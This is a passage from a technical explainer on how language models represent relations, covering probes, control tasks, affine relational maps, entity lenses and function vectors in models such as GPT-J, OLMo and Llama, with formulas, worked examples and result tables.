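Because Claude compiled the original data, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts. They kept only the facts for which the correct token was among the model's top three predictions. The probe's first choice was correct 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on single relations ranged from 30–40% for places of birth to about 85% for the languages a person speaks.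 They did not edit these models, so the results are evidence only about reading.

### Why can a trained probe succeed where derivatives fail?

A trained probe fits the differences between subjects directly, so it avoids the problem that derivatives have with S-shaped functions. For example, if F(s) = tanh(3s) and the subjects are at −1 and 1, the outputs are −0.995 and 0.995. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.995, but the derivative at both is only 0.03, so the Jacobian method would underestimate the slope by a factor of 34.

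With one dimension, setting β to 34 would fix this. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, some directions may need a factor of 34 and others no correction, and a single β cannot correct them all. A probe with enough examples can learn a separate slope for each direction.

The probe's task is also easier, because a probe trained on true answers can use anything in the state that predicts them, whereas the Jacobian method approximates the computation the model actually performs. For example, the probe may predict a person's language from the sound of the surname even if the model computes the answer differently.

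Training is not always better, however. Chanin and colleagues estimated an LRE, inverted it, and calculated a direction for each object,

v = average of W⁺(o − b),

where W⁺ is the low-rank pseudoinverse of W, and then scaled v to length 1. This gives one direction for "located in France", another for "located in China", and so on. To classify a city, they choose the direction that has the largest dot product with its hidden state. To edit it, they subtract one direction and add another at every layer. The edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the top token.

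In Llama-2-7b, these directions classified 81% of subjects correctly, and 78% of edits succeeded. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier trained on hidden states, scored 73% and 69%. Averaging the states for each object gave 70% and 55%. The ranking was the same in GPT-J, but the lead in accuracy, though not in edits, disappeared when Chanin and colleagues weighted every test item equally instead of every relation.

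The method based on derivatives beat the trained classifier, probably because the classifier had too little data. Many objects in the Relations dataset have only a few subjects, and the regression that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to eight examples had the same problem. Derivatives seem to work better when examples are scarce, and training when there are hundreds or thousands. The comparison leaves out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because there is no second country on which to test a direction for "capital: Paris".

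Chanin and colleagues also report a result that they could not explain. With an LRE estimated from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example had a different object from the direction they wanted, but only 31% if it had the same one. The formula suggests a reason. If the example is (s₁, o₁), then b = o₁ − Ws₁, and the direction before averaging is

W⁺(o − b) = W⁺(o − o₁) + W⁺Ws₁.

When o and o₁ are the same object, the first term nearly vanishes, leaving a filtered copy of one subject's state. That copy contains no information about how this object differs from the others.

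### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on probes that owe their success to their own training. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. It might simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, one builds a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and then relabelling the whole dataset to match, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. The selectivity of the probe is

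selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If the same kind of probe does almost as well with random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real labels, which is a good reason to keep relation probes linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have relied on spurious features.

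Control tasks can understate how selective a probe is. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe was highly selective. A probe can learn the random labels because each label depends only on the word, and the hidden state identifies the word.

For relations, testing on new subjects already prevents memorisation, because no method can predict a random label for a musician who was not in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues split their data this way. This split does not rule out shortcuts that generalise, such as inferring a person's language from their surname.

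A control task would have exposed the problem with the perfect fits on BATS. Pairing each noun with the plural of a different noun would create a meaningless relation that is still one-to-one, and the error would again be zero.

### Would another model with the same predictions be linear too?

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities to the next token after every text, a linear property holds in both of them or in neither. Under those conditions, linear structure is not an accident of how one model was trained.

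In the simplest case, the final states of one model are those of the other multiplied by an invertible matrix A. Suppose o = Ws + b holds in the first model. In the second, s′ = As and o′ = Ao, so

o′ = (AWA⁻¹)s′ + Ab,

which is again an affine map. Parallel offsets also stay parallel. Angles and distances can change, so scores based on cosines need not carry over.

This makes linearity a consequence of what a model predicts, not of the coordinates it uses. But the theorem applies only to the final-layer states of models with identical predictions. It therefore allows GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B to differ, and it does not cover maps that start from a middle layer, such as those of Hernandez and colleagues.

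### Does the failure of one map mean that there is no geometry?

A map from the subject's state can fail because the fact is not in that state. Chanin and colleagues note that attention heads may instead supply it directly at the end of the prompt. The map can also fail because the model is guessing. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person named Eastwood, so a correct answer about a real Eastwood does not show that the model has stored the fact.

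A relation may also need several maps. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Osaka–Japan–Eastern Asia–Asia in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used the method of Chanin and colleagues to estimate a separate map for each step in each domain, and tested it on held-out branches, for example on Asia and Africa after training on the other continents.

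In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations, and edits succeeded 35% to 67% of the time. Both scores were highest when Sakata and colleagues kept only 150 to 250 directions of the inverted map, though the models' states have thousands of dimensions. A map from one domain could often classify items from another, but edits across domains mostly failed. A researcher who pooled animals, jobs and cities into one "is part of" relation might therefore find no map that supports edits, even though each domain has one.

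Sakata and colleagues also argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain, based on a topological measure that compares clouds of points without matching up individual points. Distances between domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, while distances to sets of ordinary nouns were about 4.3. This evidence is weaker because only the hierarchy vectors had passed through an inverted map, which may account for some of the resemblance.

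Other structures do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features, but a circle cannot be split this way because each coordinate constrains the other. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

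A circle rules out a constant offset but not an affine map. "The day after" is a rotation by 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, and a rotation is a matrix, as it was for the digits of Paccanaro and Hinton. The difficulty comes when the number of days varies too. If the starting day is at angle α and the number of days adds an angle β, the new first coordinate is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

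This multiplies the day's coordinates by the number's coordinates, which no affine map of the two together can do. When the number is fixed, the map is linear in the day's coordinates.

A matrix that fits only seven weekdays would prove nothing, so Engels and colleagues intervened on the model's internal state. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of their 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 equivalent prompts about months. They moved the state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average over prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day.

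The circle may not be a continuous ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the state gradually from one day to the next in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also found that clock times shift the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. These results count against the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the gaps might represent times of day, which was based on "very late on Monday" lying slightly towards Tuesday.

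For a relation such as "the day after", seven separate points are enough. It is less clear that models answer these questions by rotating. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and others that concludes Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The intervention by Engels and colleagues cannot distinguish rotation from addition, because changing the starting day changes the answer whichever method the later layers use.

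## Does a high score show that the model encodes the relation itself?

In GPT-J, the affine map for capitals predicts 88% of the model's answers, and the map for chief executives predicts 6%. The model might encode the relation "capital of" linearly and the other relation in some different way, but capitals might also score well because the training text mentions pairs such as France and Paris together so often. The map might also extract a broad property that many relations share, or the hidden state for France might make "Paris" a likely answer whatever relation the prompt specifies.

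### Frequency in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested the role of frequency on 25 factual relations. They used the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training text and copies of each model saved during training. They searched about two trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training sequence. This count only approximates how often the text states the fact, because a text can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital of France. They then estimated an LRE for each relation at eight stages of training and measured its causality score.

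In OLMo-7B, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count. The correlations with how often the subject or the object appeared at all were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. In GPT-J, relations whose pairs co-occurred more than 1,097 times on average had a mean causality score above 0.9. The threshold was 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training hardly mattered. If a relation's pairs had already appeared often enough after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the text, the model very likely had a good map for it by then. (Merullo and colleagues report a separate "hard" score for edits that make the new object the top answer, so their main score is more lenient than the one Hernandez and colleagues used.)

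Better learning of common facts probably doesn't fully explain why frequency matters, even though accuracy also rises with co-occurrence (correlation 0.74). OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars after five examples, but its causality score for that relation is only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average, so a model can know rare facts without having a good affine map for them.

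Map scores can also be used to estimate frequency in the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo to predict how often an object appears in the training text from the scores of the model's maps, then applied it to GPT-J. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's answer probabilities. But it did little better than always guessing the average when predicting how often the subject and object appear together.

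Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker effect when they compared document counts with faithfulness for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The correlation was 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.57 for the object alone, whereas Merullo and colleagues had found a stronger correlation for co-occurrence. The two studies used different relations, scores and counting methods, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

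Frequency is probably not the whole explanation. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) covers 70 relations in 11 models and examines how well a model infers facts that its training text doesn't state, such as the native language of someone who grew up and went to school in France. The more linear a relation was before fine-tuning, the better the model generalised afterwards, even after controlling for recall, relation size and subject frequency. However, the study did not control for co-occurrence, the best predictor for Merullo and colleagues. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* also gives a theoretical reason to expect a second factor. It derives that, in a simplified model, training preserves a direction according to how common it is in the data multiplied by how useful it is for prediction.

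These results affect comparisons between relations, but they don't make the map for capitals any less real. If chief executives score badly because the text rarely mentions them alongside their companies, the low score reflects the training data rather than the kind of relation. All the correlations here compare different relations, so settling this would require training models on texts that differ in how often the same relation appears.

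### One map for several relations

Christ and colleagues propose that a map extracts a coarse property, such as the country something is associated with, rather than one particular relation. They use the true objects both to train their maps and to score them, so their scores measure accuracy.

They began by compressing the maps. Instead of giving each relation r its own matrix, they built all the matrices from shared parts:

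W_r = A(r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + … + r_kC_k)B.

The outer matrices A and B and the small inner matrices C are the same for every relation. Only the numbers r₁ to r_k differ, and the system calculates them from the language model's vector for the relation. The system has fewer than a million adjustable numbers, but it scored higher on the 47 relations than separate Jacobian maps, which have about 788 million numbers in total and averaged 41%. The comparison favors the system's compressed maps, because they were trained on far more than the eight examples used for each Jacobian map. On pairs held out of training in the larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

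To find out what the maps have in common, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. This gives a table F, in which

F(j, l) = the accuracy of relation j's map on relation l's subjects.

If every map were specific to its relation, each would score high only on that relation. This is nearly true for the original 47 relations, although several scores on other relations exceed 0.7. The 79-relation set is a better test because its relations overlap more. It adds, for example, the countries of ethnic groups and urban areas, the antonyms of nouns and adverbs, and the years wars began.

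In the larger set, the relations fall into groups, and a map trained on one relation works for the others in its group. One group contains relations whose objects are countries, whether the subjects are landmarks or languages. Another contains the antonyms of adjectives and nouns. Scores are zero between groups that have no property in common. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic score around 0.65 on any of the three relations, and the occupation map scores higher on characteristics than the map trained on them.

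The gender result is the weakest of these. There are only two possible answers, "man" and "woman", so random guessing would score about 0.5, and the three relations have just 19, 38 and 30 pairs. Country maps have many more possible answers, so one is less likely to succeed on another relation's subjects by luck. The antonym block is good evidence that maps transfer, but antonyms fit the idea of a property less well, because "cold" is not a property of "hot" in the way that France is a property of the Eiffel Tower. A map that gives antonyms for both nouns and adjectives seems to have captured the relation itself.

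Some of the expected groups did not appear. Maps for the genders of actors, athletes and other named people formed a block separate from occupations and degrees. Maps for relations about age did not work on each other's relations at all. Other blocks have a trivial cause. The map for a word's first letter does well on superlatives because "strongest" tends to start with the same token as "strong".

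This test measures only prediction, and Sakata and colleagues found that their cross-domain maps could predict well without producing successful edits. Two maps can therefore give the same answers while describing different things in the model.

Christ and colleagues also tried to produce maps for relations that were not in the training data. They trained the system on three-quarters of the relations and then gave it only the vector for an unseen one. In the 79-relation set, this worked only when the training relations included one so similar that the two maps were interchangeable. One would expect this result if the system had learned a few properties and could only select from them.

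The result was very different on the 50 arithmetic relations that add or subtract a fixed number, where the system's maps for held-out relations were right 96% of the time. When the researchers replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the system could still memorise its training data but did far worse on new pairs, so it had been relying on the meaning in the original vectors.

A coarse property can't explain this result, because all 50 relations map numbers to numbers, and the system has to answer 19 for "13 plus 6" but 10 for "13 minus 3". Affine maps can therefore be specific to one relation. The maps for countries may be coarser because the dataset contains no relations similar enough to require finer distinctions, or because the model's hidden states group those relations together.

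### What the subject evokes without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues take the relation out of the prompt altogether. They put a subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and ask whether its hidden state already favours the object. Their tool, the entity lens, comes from the rearranged LRE formula, which adds an anchor shared by all subjects to a term that depends on the subject. The contrastive entity lens drops the anchor, and with it the need for β, and takes the Jacobians from the neutral prompt:

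CEL(s) = mean[Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)],

where the sᵢ are eight reference subjects of the same type as s, such as other countries. Subtracting them removes what countries have in common, so the lens for Russia should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe".

This subtraction can also remove the answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested the lens on 61 French speakers and looked at the rank of the word "French". Its median rank was 47 when none of the eight reference people were French and 665 when all of them were. They therefore prefer a noncontrastive version, which leaves out the subtraction:

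NEL(s) = mean[Jᵢs].

With this version, the rank was 64 and 55 for the same two groups of reference people.

A relation's score measures how highly the lens ranks the model's own answers. The answer for each subject comes from an ordinary prompt with eight examples, and the score is the median rank over subjects, taken on a logarithmic scale. In OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive lens gave the model's answers a median rank of about 7 in the whole vocabulary for capitals and around 32,000 for chief executives.

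Across 28 relations, the correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74 for the contrastive lens and 0.77 for the noncontrastive one. The contrastive figure would have been only 0.42 without a correction to the scoring of two relations about years. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out each type of subject in turn, so it doesn't depend on the 11 relations about people. The table shows how the results vary across models, with the plain logit lens for comparison.

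| Model | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

OLMo-3-7B, the main model in the study, gives the best results. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the logit lens predicts faithfulness better than either entity lens, although it is much simpler. These differences are uncertain because there are so few relations. Even the correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

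The correlation also depends on the wording of the prompt. For Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of 0.34. The states at the very start of a text were unusually large, so Rohweder and colleagues added a line break before the subject, and the correlation rose to 0.66. Other wordings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The line break had a technical reason, but they added it after seeing the first result, so 0.66 is weaker evidence than a correlation from a prompt chosen in advance.

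A high correlation could also arise because the lens and the LRE are both averages of Jacobians. If derivatives work badly for obscure people with long names, both methods will fail on them, whatever the model associates with those people. Rohweder and colleagues therefore ran a check without derivatives, letting the model write freely about each subject and recording how often the text mentioned the object. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the object in its top five. Calculated from their published figures, its correlation with faithfulness is about 0.70.

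Capitals fit this pattern less well. The model's text mentioned the capital for only 29% of countries, yet the map for capitals was faithful for 88% of them. The lens is also much worse at explaining differences within a relation. Across individual facts, Rohweder and colleagues found a typical correlation of only 0.24 between the answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE, and for some relations the correlation was negative. They attribute this partly to faults in the dataset. So far, what a subject evokes helps to explain why the sport relation scores higher than the mother relation, but not why the map works for some athletes and fails for others.

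### When there are few answers to choose from

A map can also score well because it has few objects to choose from. The relation between landmarks and continents has only five objects, and each continent is shared by 189 landmarks on average (an object cardinality of 189). The map for this relation reached 92% faithfulness, although the lens typically ranked the right continent only about 270th. With so few options, the map can choose correctly even when a landmark is not strongly associated with its continent.

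Across all 28 relations, object cardinality had a correlation of just 0.36 with faithfulness and was almost unrelated to the lens score. Controlling for it raised the lens's correlation from 0.74 to 0.76. Cardinality therefore does not explain the lens result, but it does account for many of the exceptions. Names and genders, people and universities, and landmarks and continents had the most faithful maps relative to their lens scores. Fathers, mothers and chief executives, with hundreds of different answers and about one subject for each, had the least faithful. (Universities are not really a case of high cardinality, at 1.3, but the model's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so the effective number of answers is much smaller.)

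*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* shows that linear structure can supply an answer even when there is no fact to recall. The paper tested four models with questions about 3,000 invented subjects, such as which constellation contains the star "Bolo-03459", to which one answer was Scorpius. The better an affine map fitted a relation on real subjects, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. This association remained significant under five of six controls for how varied a relation's answers are. It was not significant under the sixth, which controlled for the effective number of answers, so the number of answers may explain part of the association.

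### Swapping the parts of two maps

A map consists of a term that depends on the subject, βWs, and a constant, b. Rohweder and colleagues wanted to know which of them carries the relation. They combined the constant from the map for capitals with the subject term from the map for largest cities:

output = βW(largest city)s + b(capital).

If the matrix carries the relation, this hybrid should name the largest city. If the constant carries it, the hybrid should name the capital.

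A constant can do this even though it is the same for every country. It works if the subject term raises the scores of all the country's major cities and the constant raises the scores of words that are capitals of any country. Here is an example with made-up scores for Nigeria, whose capital is Abuja and whose largest city is Lagos.

| Word | Nigeria's subject term | Constant for capitals | Constant for largest cities | Total, capitals | Total, largest cities |
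|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuja | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Lagos | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ottawa | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Toronto | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Neither constant gives the right answer for Nigeria by itself, and the subject term doesn't distinguish between Abuja and Lagos. The constants and the subject term together give the right city for both relations.

The real test used OLMo-3-7B and the 22 countries for which the model correctly names a capital and a different largest city. A second test used 24 athletes, with their sports and positions. The table shows how many answers were right with each subject term. The constant always came from the relation named in the first column.

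| Relation | Its own term | The paired relation's term | Term from a currency prompt | Term from "{} is known for" | No subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | – | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | – | 21 | 6 |

The map produced 12 capitals with its own subject term and 12 with the subject term for largest cities, so for these countries, much of what distinguishes "capital" from "largest city" must be in the constant. The subject term is still essential, because the constant alone produced no capitals. The term also has to supply information about the particular country, because using the neutral-prompt term from a different country gave no correct answers.

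But the constant does not carry everything about the relation, because the subject term from a prompt about currencies produced only half as many capitals as the one for largest cities. The matrices for capitals and largest cities seem to share something that the matrix for currencies lacks, probably a tendency to produce city names. The constant is also not independent of the matrix for capitals, because its formula includes the Jacobians for that relation.

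Success with the other relation's term is less surprising for the athletes than for the two cities. A pitcher plays baseball and a quarterback plays American football, so the position usually determines the sport, and a subject term that conveys the sport narrows down the position. The constants alone also gave the right answer for six or seven athletes.

### Does this fit the idea of shared properties?

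The country result is compatible with what Christ and colleagues found. The matrix could extract a coarse property, such as a country's major cities, while the constant narrows it down to capitals. Their experiment can't show this division, because they moved the matrix and the constant to the new relation together. The swap is, however, evidence against the stronger claim that maps aren't specific to a relation. The complete maps for capitals and largest cities give different answers for the same countries, even though both extract cities.

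How much a constant can do depends on the relation. For addition, it could in principle do everything. Suppose the word for the number y gets the score

2xy − y² + 2ky

when the subject is x. The highest score is at y = x + k. The subject appears only in the first term and the amount to add appears only in the last, so "plus 6" and "plus 7" could have the same matrix and different constants.

"The next day" and "the previous day" cannot have the same subject term. Suppose they did, and write S(Monday, Tuesday) for the score that this term gives "Tuesday" when the subject is Monday. For "the next day", S plus the day's constant must be higher for the day after the subject than for the day before it. If we add up these comparisons over the whole week, each day's constant appears once on each side and cancels out. The total of S for following days must therefore exceed the total for preceding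 days. "The previous day" requires the opposite, so the two relations need different matrices.

Word forms also seem to depend mainly on the matrix, since Xia and Kalita's maps for them worked almost as well without the constant. The swap therefore shows where two similar relations about countries differ, and we can't assume the same for plurals or antonyms.

Independent evidence indicates that models recall facts by adding up separate contributions from the subject and the relation. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) measured how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8b raises the scores of possible answers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mostly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read mostly from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless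 of the subject. Both groups raise the score of Italy. The heads that read from the subject sometimes contribute irrelevant facts. One still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

A head that doesn't read from the subject produces the same output for every subject, so in an LRE its output would belong to the constant. But Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which read from both the subject and the relation. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division between the two parts is probably not clean.

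The swap is harder to reconcile with the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues found in small models, where a subject's vector stores the answer to each relation separately and the feed-forward network selects one. When those models were too small to store all their facts, 78–84% of their mistakes were answers to a different question about the right subject. If OLMo-3-7B stored capitals and largest cities separately, a matrix that extracted only the largest city would discard the capital, and the capital's constant could not restore it. The swap suggests that the extracted information overlaps, at least for these two relations. The capital is also often the largest city, an overlap that the random facts in those small models lacked.

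### How far can 22 countries be trusted?

Twelve correct answers out of 22 is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 73%. Comparing two methods on the same countries is more precise, because only the countries on which they differ matter. For capitals, the swapped subject term kept 11 of the 12 correct answers and gained one. For largest cities, it lost four and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so the apparent difference between the two directions of the swap may not be real. The drop with the currency term is more convincing, with six losses for capitals, seven for largest cities, and no gains for either.

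Rohweder and colleagues also estimated the constant 500 times from different reference countries. On average, the map named 10.7 capitals with its own subject term and 9.7 with the swapped one. For largest cities, the averages were 11.3 and 9.3. The tie at 12 was slightly lucky, but the map usually loses only one or two answers after the swap. The repetitions show that the result does not depend on a particular set of reference countries, but they don't test whether it would hold for other test countries, because they all used the same 22. Rohweder and colleagues also chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment, which used the same athletes and seven of the same countries.

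The map itself is not very accurate for these countries. It produced seven of the nine capitals from the original dataset but only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are rarer in text. This fits the findings on frequency. Some of its errors were cities strongly associated with the country, such as "Paris" for Morocco and Ivory Coast and "Geneva" for Switzerland.

A larger test would need more pairs of relations that share many subjects and both have accurate maps. The Relations dataset has only two such pairs, and Rohweder and colleagues used both.

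## How are function vectors extracted and scored?

An affine map starts from the subject's hidden state, but Todd and colleagues looked at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, to see whether the hidden state there encodes the task. In a crude first attempt, they averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token, after layer 12, over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms. When they added this average to the hidden state in a new prompt without examples, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. A whole hidden state contains much besides the task, so they next looked for the model components that add the task information.

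### Finding the heads

They considered only attention heads, because only heads can move information from the examples to the last token. For each task t, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and averaged each head's output a at the last token:

āₜ = mean of a(p) over the prompts p for task t.

They then ran the model on shuffled-label prompts and replaced one head's output with its average āₜ. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

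CIE = P(y | shuffled prompt, with a replaced by āₜ) − P(y | shuffled prompt).

This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one component. Here the effect is the improvement that correct examples make over shuffled ones. Averaging the CIE over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE). The function vector is the sum of the task averages of the heads with the highest AIE:

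vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the selected heads.

Here is a made-up example with two tasks and three heads that each output only two numbers. Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 after shuffled examples, and 0.30 when head A's output is replaced with its average for antonyms. Head A's effect on this prompt is the difference, 0.20.

| Head | Average output, antonyms | Average output, capitals | Effect, antonyms | Effect, capitals | AIE |
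|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3,0) | (0,1) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | (1,2) | (−2,3) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | (0,5) | (0,5) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If we keep the top two heads, the function vector is (3,0) + (1,2) = (4,2) for antonyms and (0,1) + (−2,3) = (−2,4) for capitals. Head C has the largest output, but it makes almost no difference to the answer, so we leave it out. Both tasks use the same heads and differ only in what those heads produce.

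Todd and colleagues ranked GPT-J's 448 attention heads on 18 abstractive tasks (those whose answer is not in the prompt) and kept the top ten, because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number. For Llama 2 70B, they kept 100 of 5,120. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average, so no single head is responsible for a task. The method tests one head at a time, so it could miss heads that matter only in combination.

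The selected heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples. Three of the ten heads selected in GPT-J also behave like induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The other seven don't do this on random repeated text, so ordinary copying does not account for the whole vector.

Researchers still use this ranking, with variations. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that most heads score close to zero and a few score much higher, which supports keeping only a small set of heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) keeps the ranking but extracts a separate vector from each prompt instead of averaging over many. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) ranks heads by their effect on prompts with no examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific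 Computation* (2026) compares the ranking with a procedure that selects heads by how far they deviate from a mean-field approximation, which replaces detailed interactions with averages.

### Scoring the vector

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state h at the last token of a new prompt,

h′ = h + vₜ,

about a third of the way through the model. This is layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. An answer is correct if the model's top token is the first token of the right answer.

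Some of the selected heads are in later layers than the one where the researchers added the vector. One of GPT-J's ten is in layer 24, so its output enters the computation 15 layers early. This is possible because every layer writes to the same residual stream. When the researchers instead added each head's average output at its own layer, results were similar on most tasks, but worse on French translation and better on past tenses.

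The test uses only items that the model answers correctly after ten examples. A score of 57.5% therefore means that the vector recovers the correct answer for 57.5% of those items, not of all items. The table shows results for the six main tasks and 34 others.

| Model and tasks | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
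| GPT-J, six tasks | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, six tasks, average hidden state instead | 39.1% | 79.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), six tasks | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, six tasks | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, 34 further tasks | – | 80.4% | – | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 further tasks | – | 93.0% | – | 74.2% |

The zero-shot scores are the stronger evidence, because shuffled examples still give clues to the task. Llama 2 70B gets more than half of the items right when given shuffled examples and no vector.

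The comparison with simple averaging supports this. Adding the average hidden state works fairly well after shuffled examples but raises zero-shot accuracy by only four points, so its effect seems to depend on the format the examples provide. Layer 9 may not be the best layer at which to add the average, however, since it reached 24.3% accuracy on antonyms at layer 12.

The 34 further tasks include many extractive ones, such as picking the fruit from a list of animals. The researchers ranked the heads using only abstractive tasks, so success on the extractive ones suggests that the same heads matter for a wider range of tasks. The averages are harder to interpret, because a random choice from a list of three words is right a third of the time. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on four tasks: lowercasing a first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and judging sentiment.

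### Other templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues next added the same vectors to prompts in 20 other templates. GPT-J's average score rose from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled labels and from 6.2% to 40.0% with zero-shot prompts. The zero-shot scores varied widely between templates and tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

Another test uses ordinary sentences that say nothing about the task. For example, GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills. With the vector for capitals, it continues "you think of Amsterdam". The table gives the lowest and highest scores over five sentences per task, or three for capitals.

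| Task | Question-and-answer prompt, with vector | Sentences, no vector | Sentences, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 83% | 4–23% | 57–72% |
| Capitalise | 71% | 4–13% | 76–98% |
| Antonym | 48% | 0–3% | 46–68% |
| Singular → plural | 47% | 0% | 36–83% |
| English → French | 45% | 0% | 19–51% |
| Present → past | 20% | 0–1% | 16–67% |

Several tasks scored higher in ordinary sentences than in the format used for the examples, probably partly because of how the answers were scored. In the sentences, an answer counts if it appears anywhere in the next five tokens (ten for capitals), and the researchers add the vector again at every new token. The question-and-answer test allows only one token. Four of the six tasks scored lowest on "When I think of x, I usually", where the natural next word is "think", which leaves fewer tokens for the answer.

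One of the sentences used to test the antonym vector ends "can be understood as a synonym for". With the vector added, GPT-J gave an antonym in 53% of cases, so the vector can override a prompt for the opposite task. With the French vector added, GPT-J translated "knight" and then kept writing in French, so the vector seems to encode something like "switch to French" as well as "translate this word".

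### Why is this not word arithmetic?

Antonyms and longer cycles are both evidence against treating the function vector as an offset. The vector that Todd and colleagues extracted for the next item in a sequence mapped Sunday to Monday, December to January and z to a, and their vector for the previous item mapped Sunday to Saturday and January to December.

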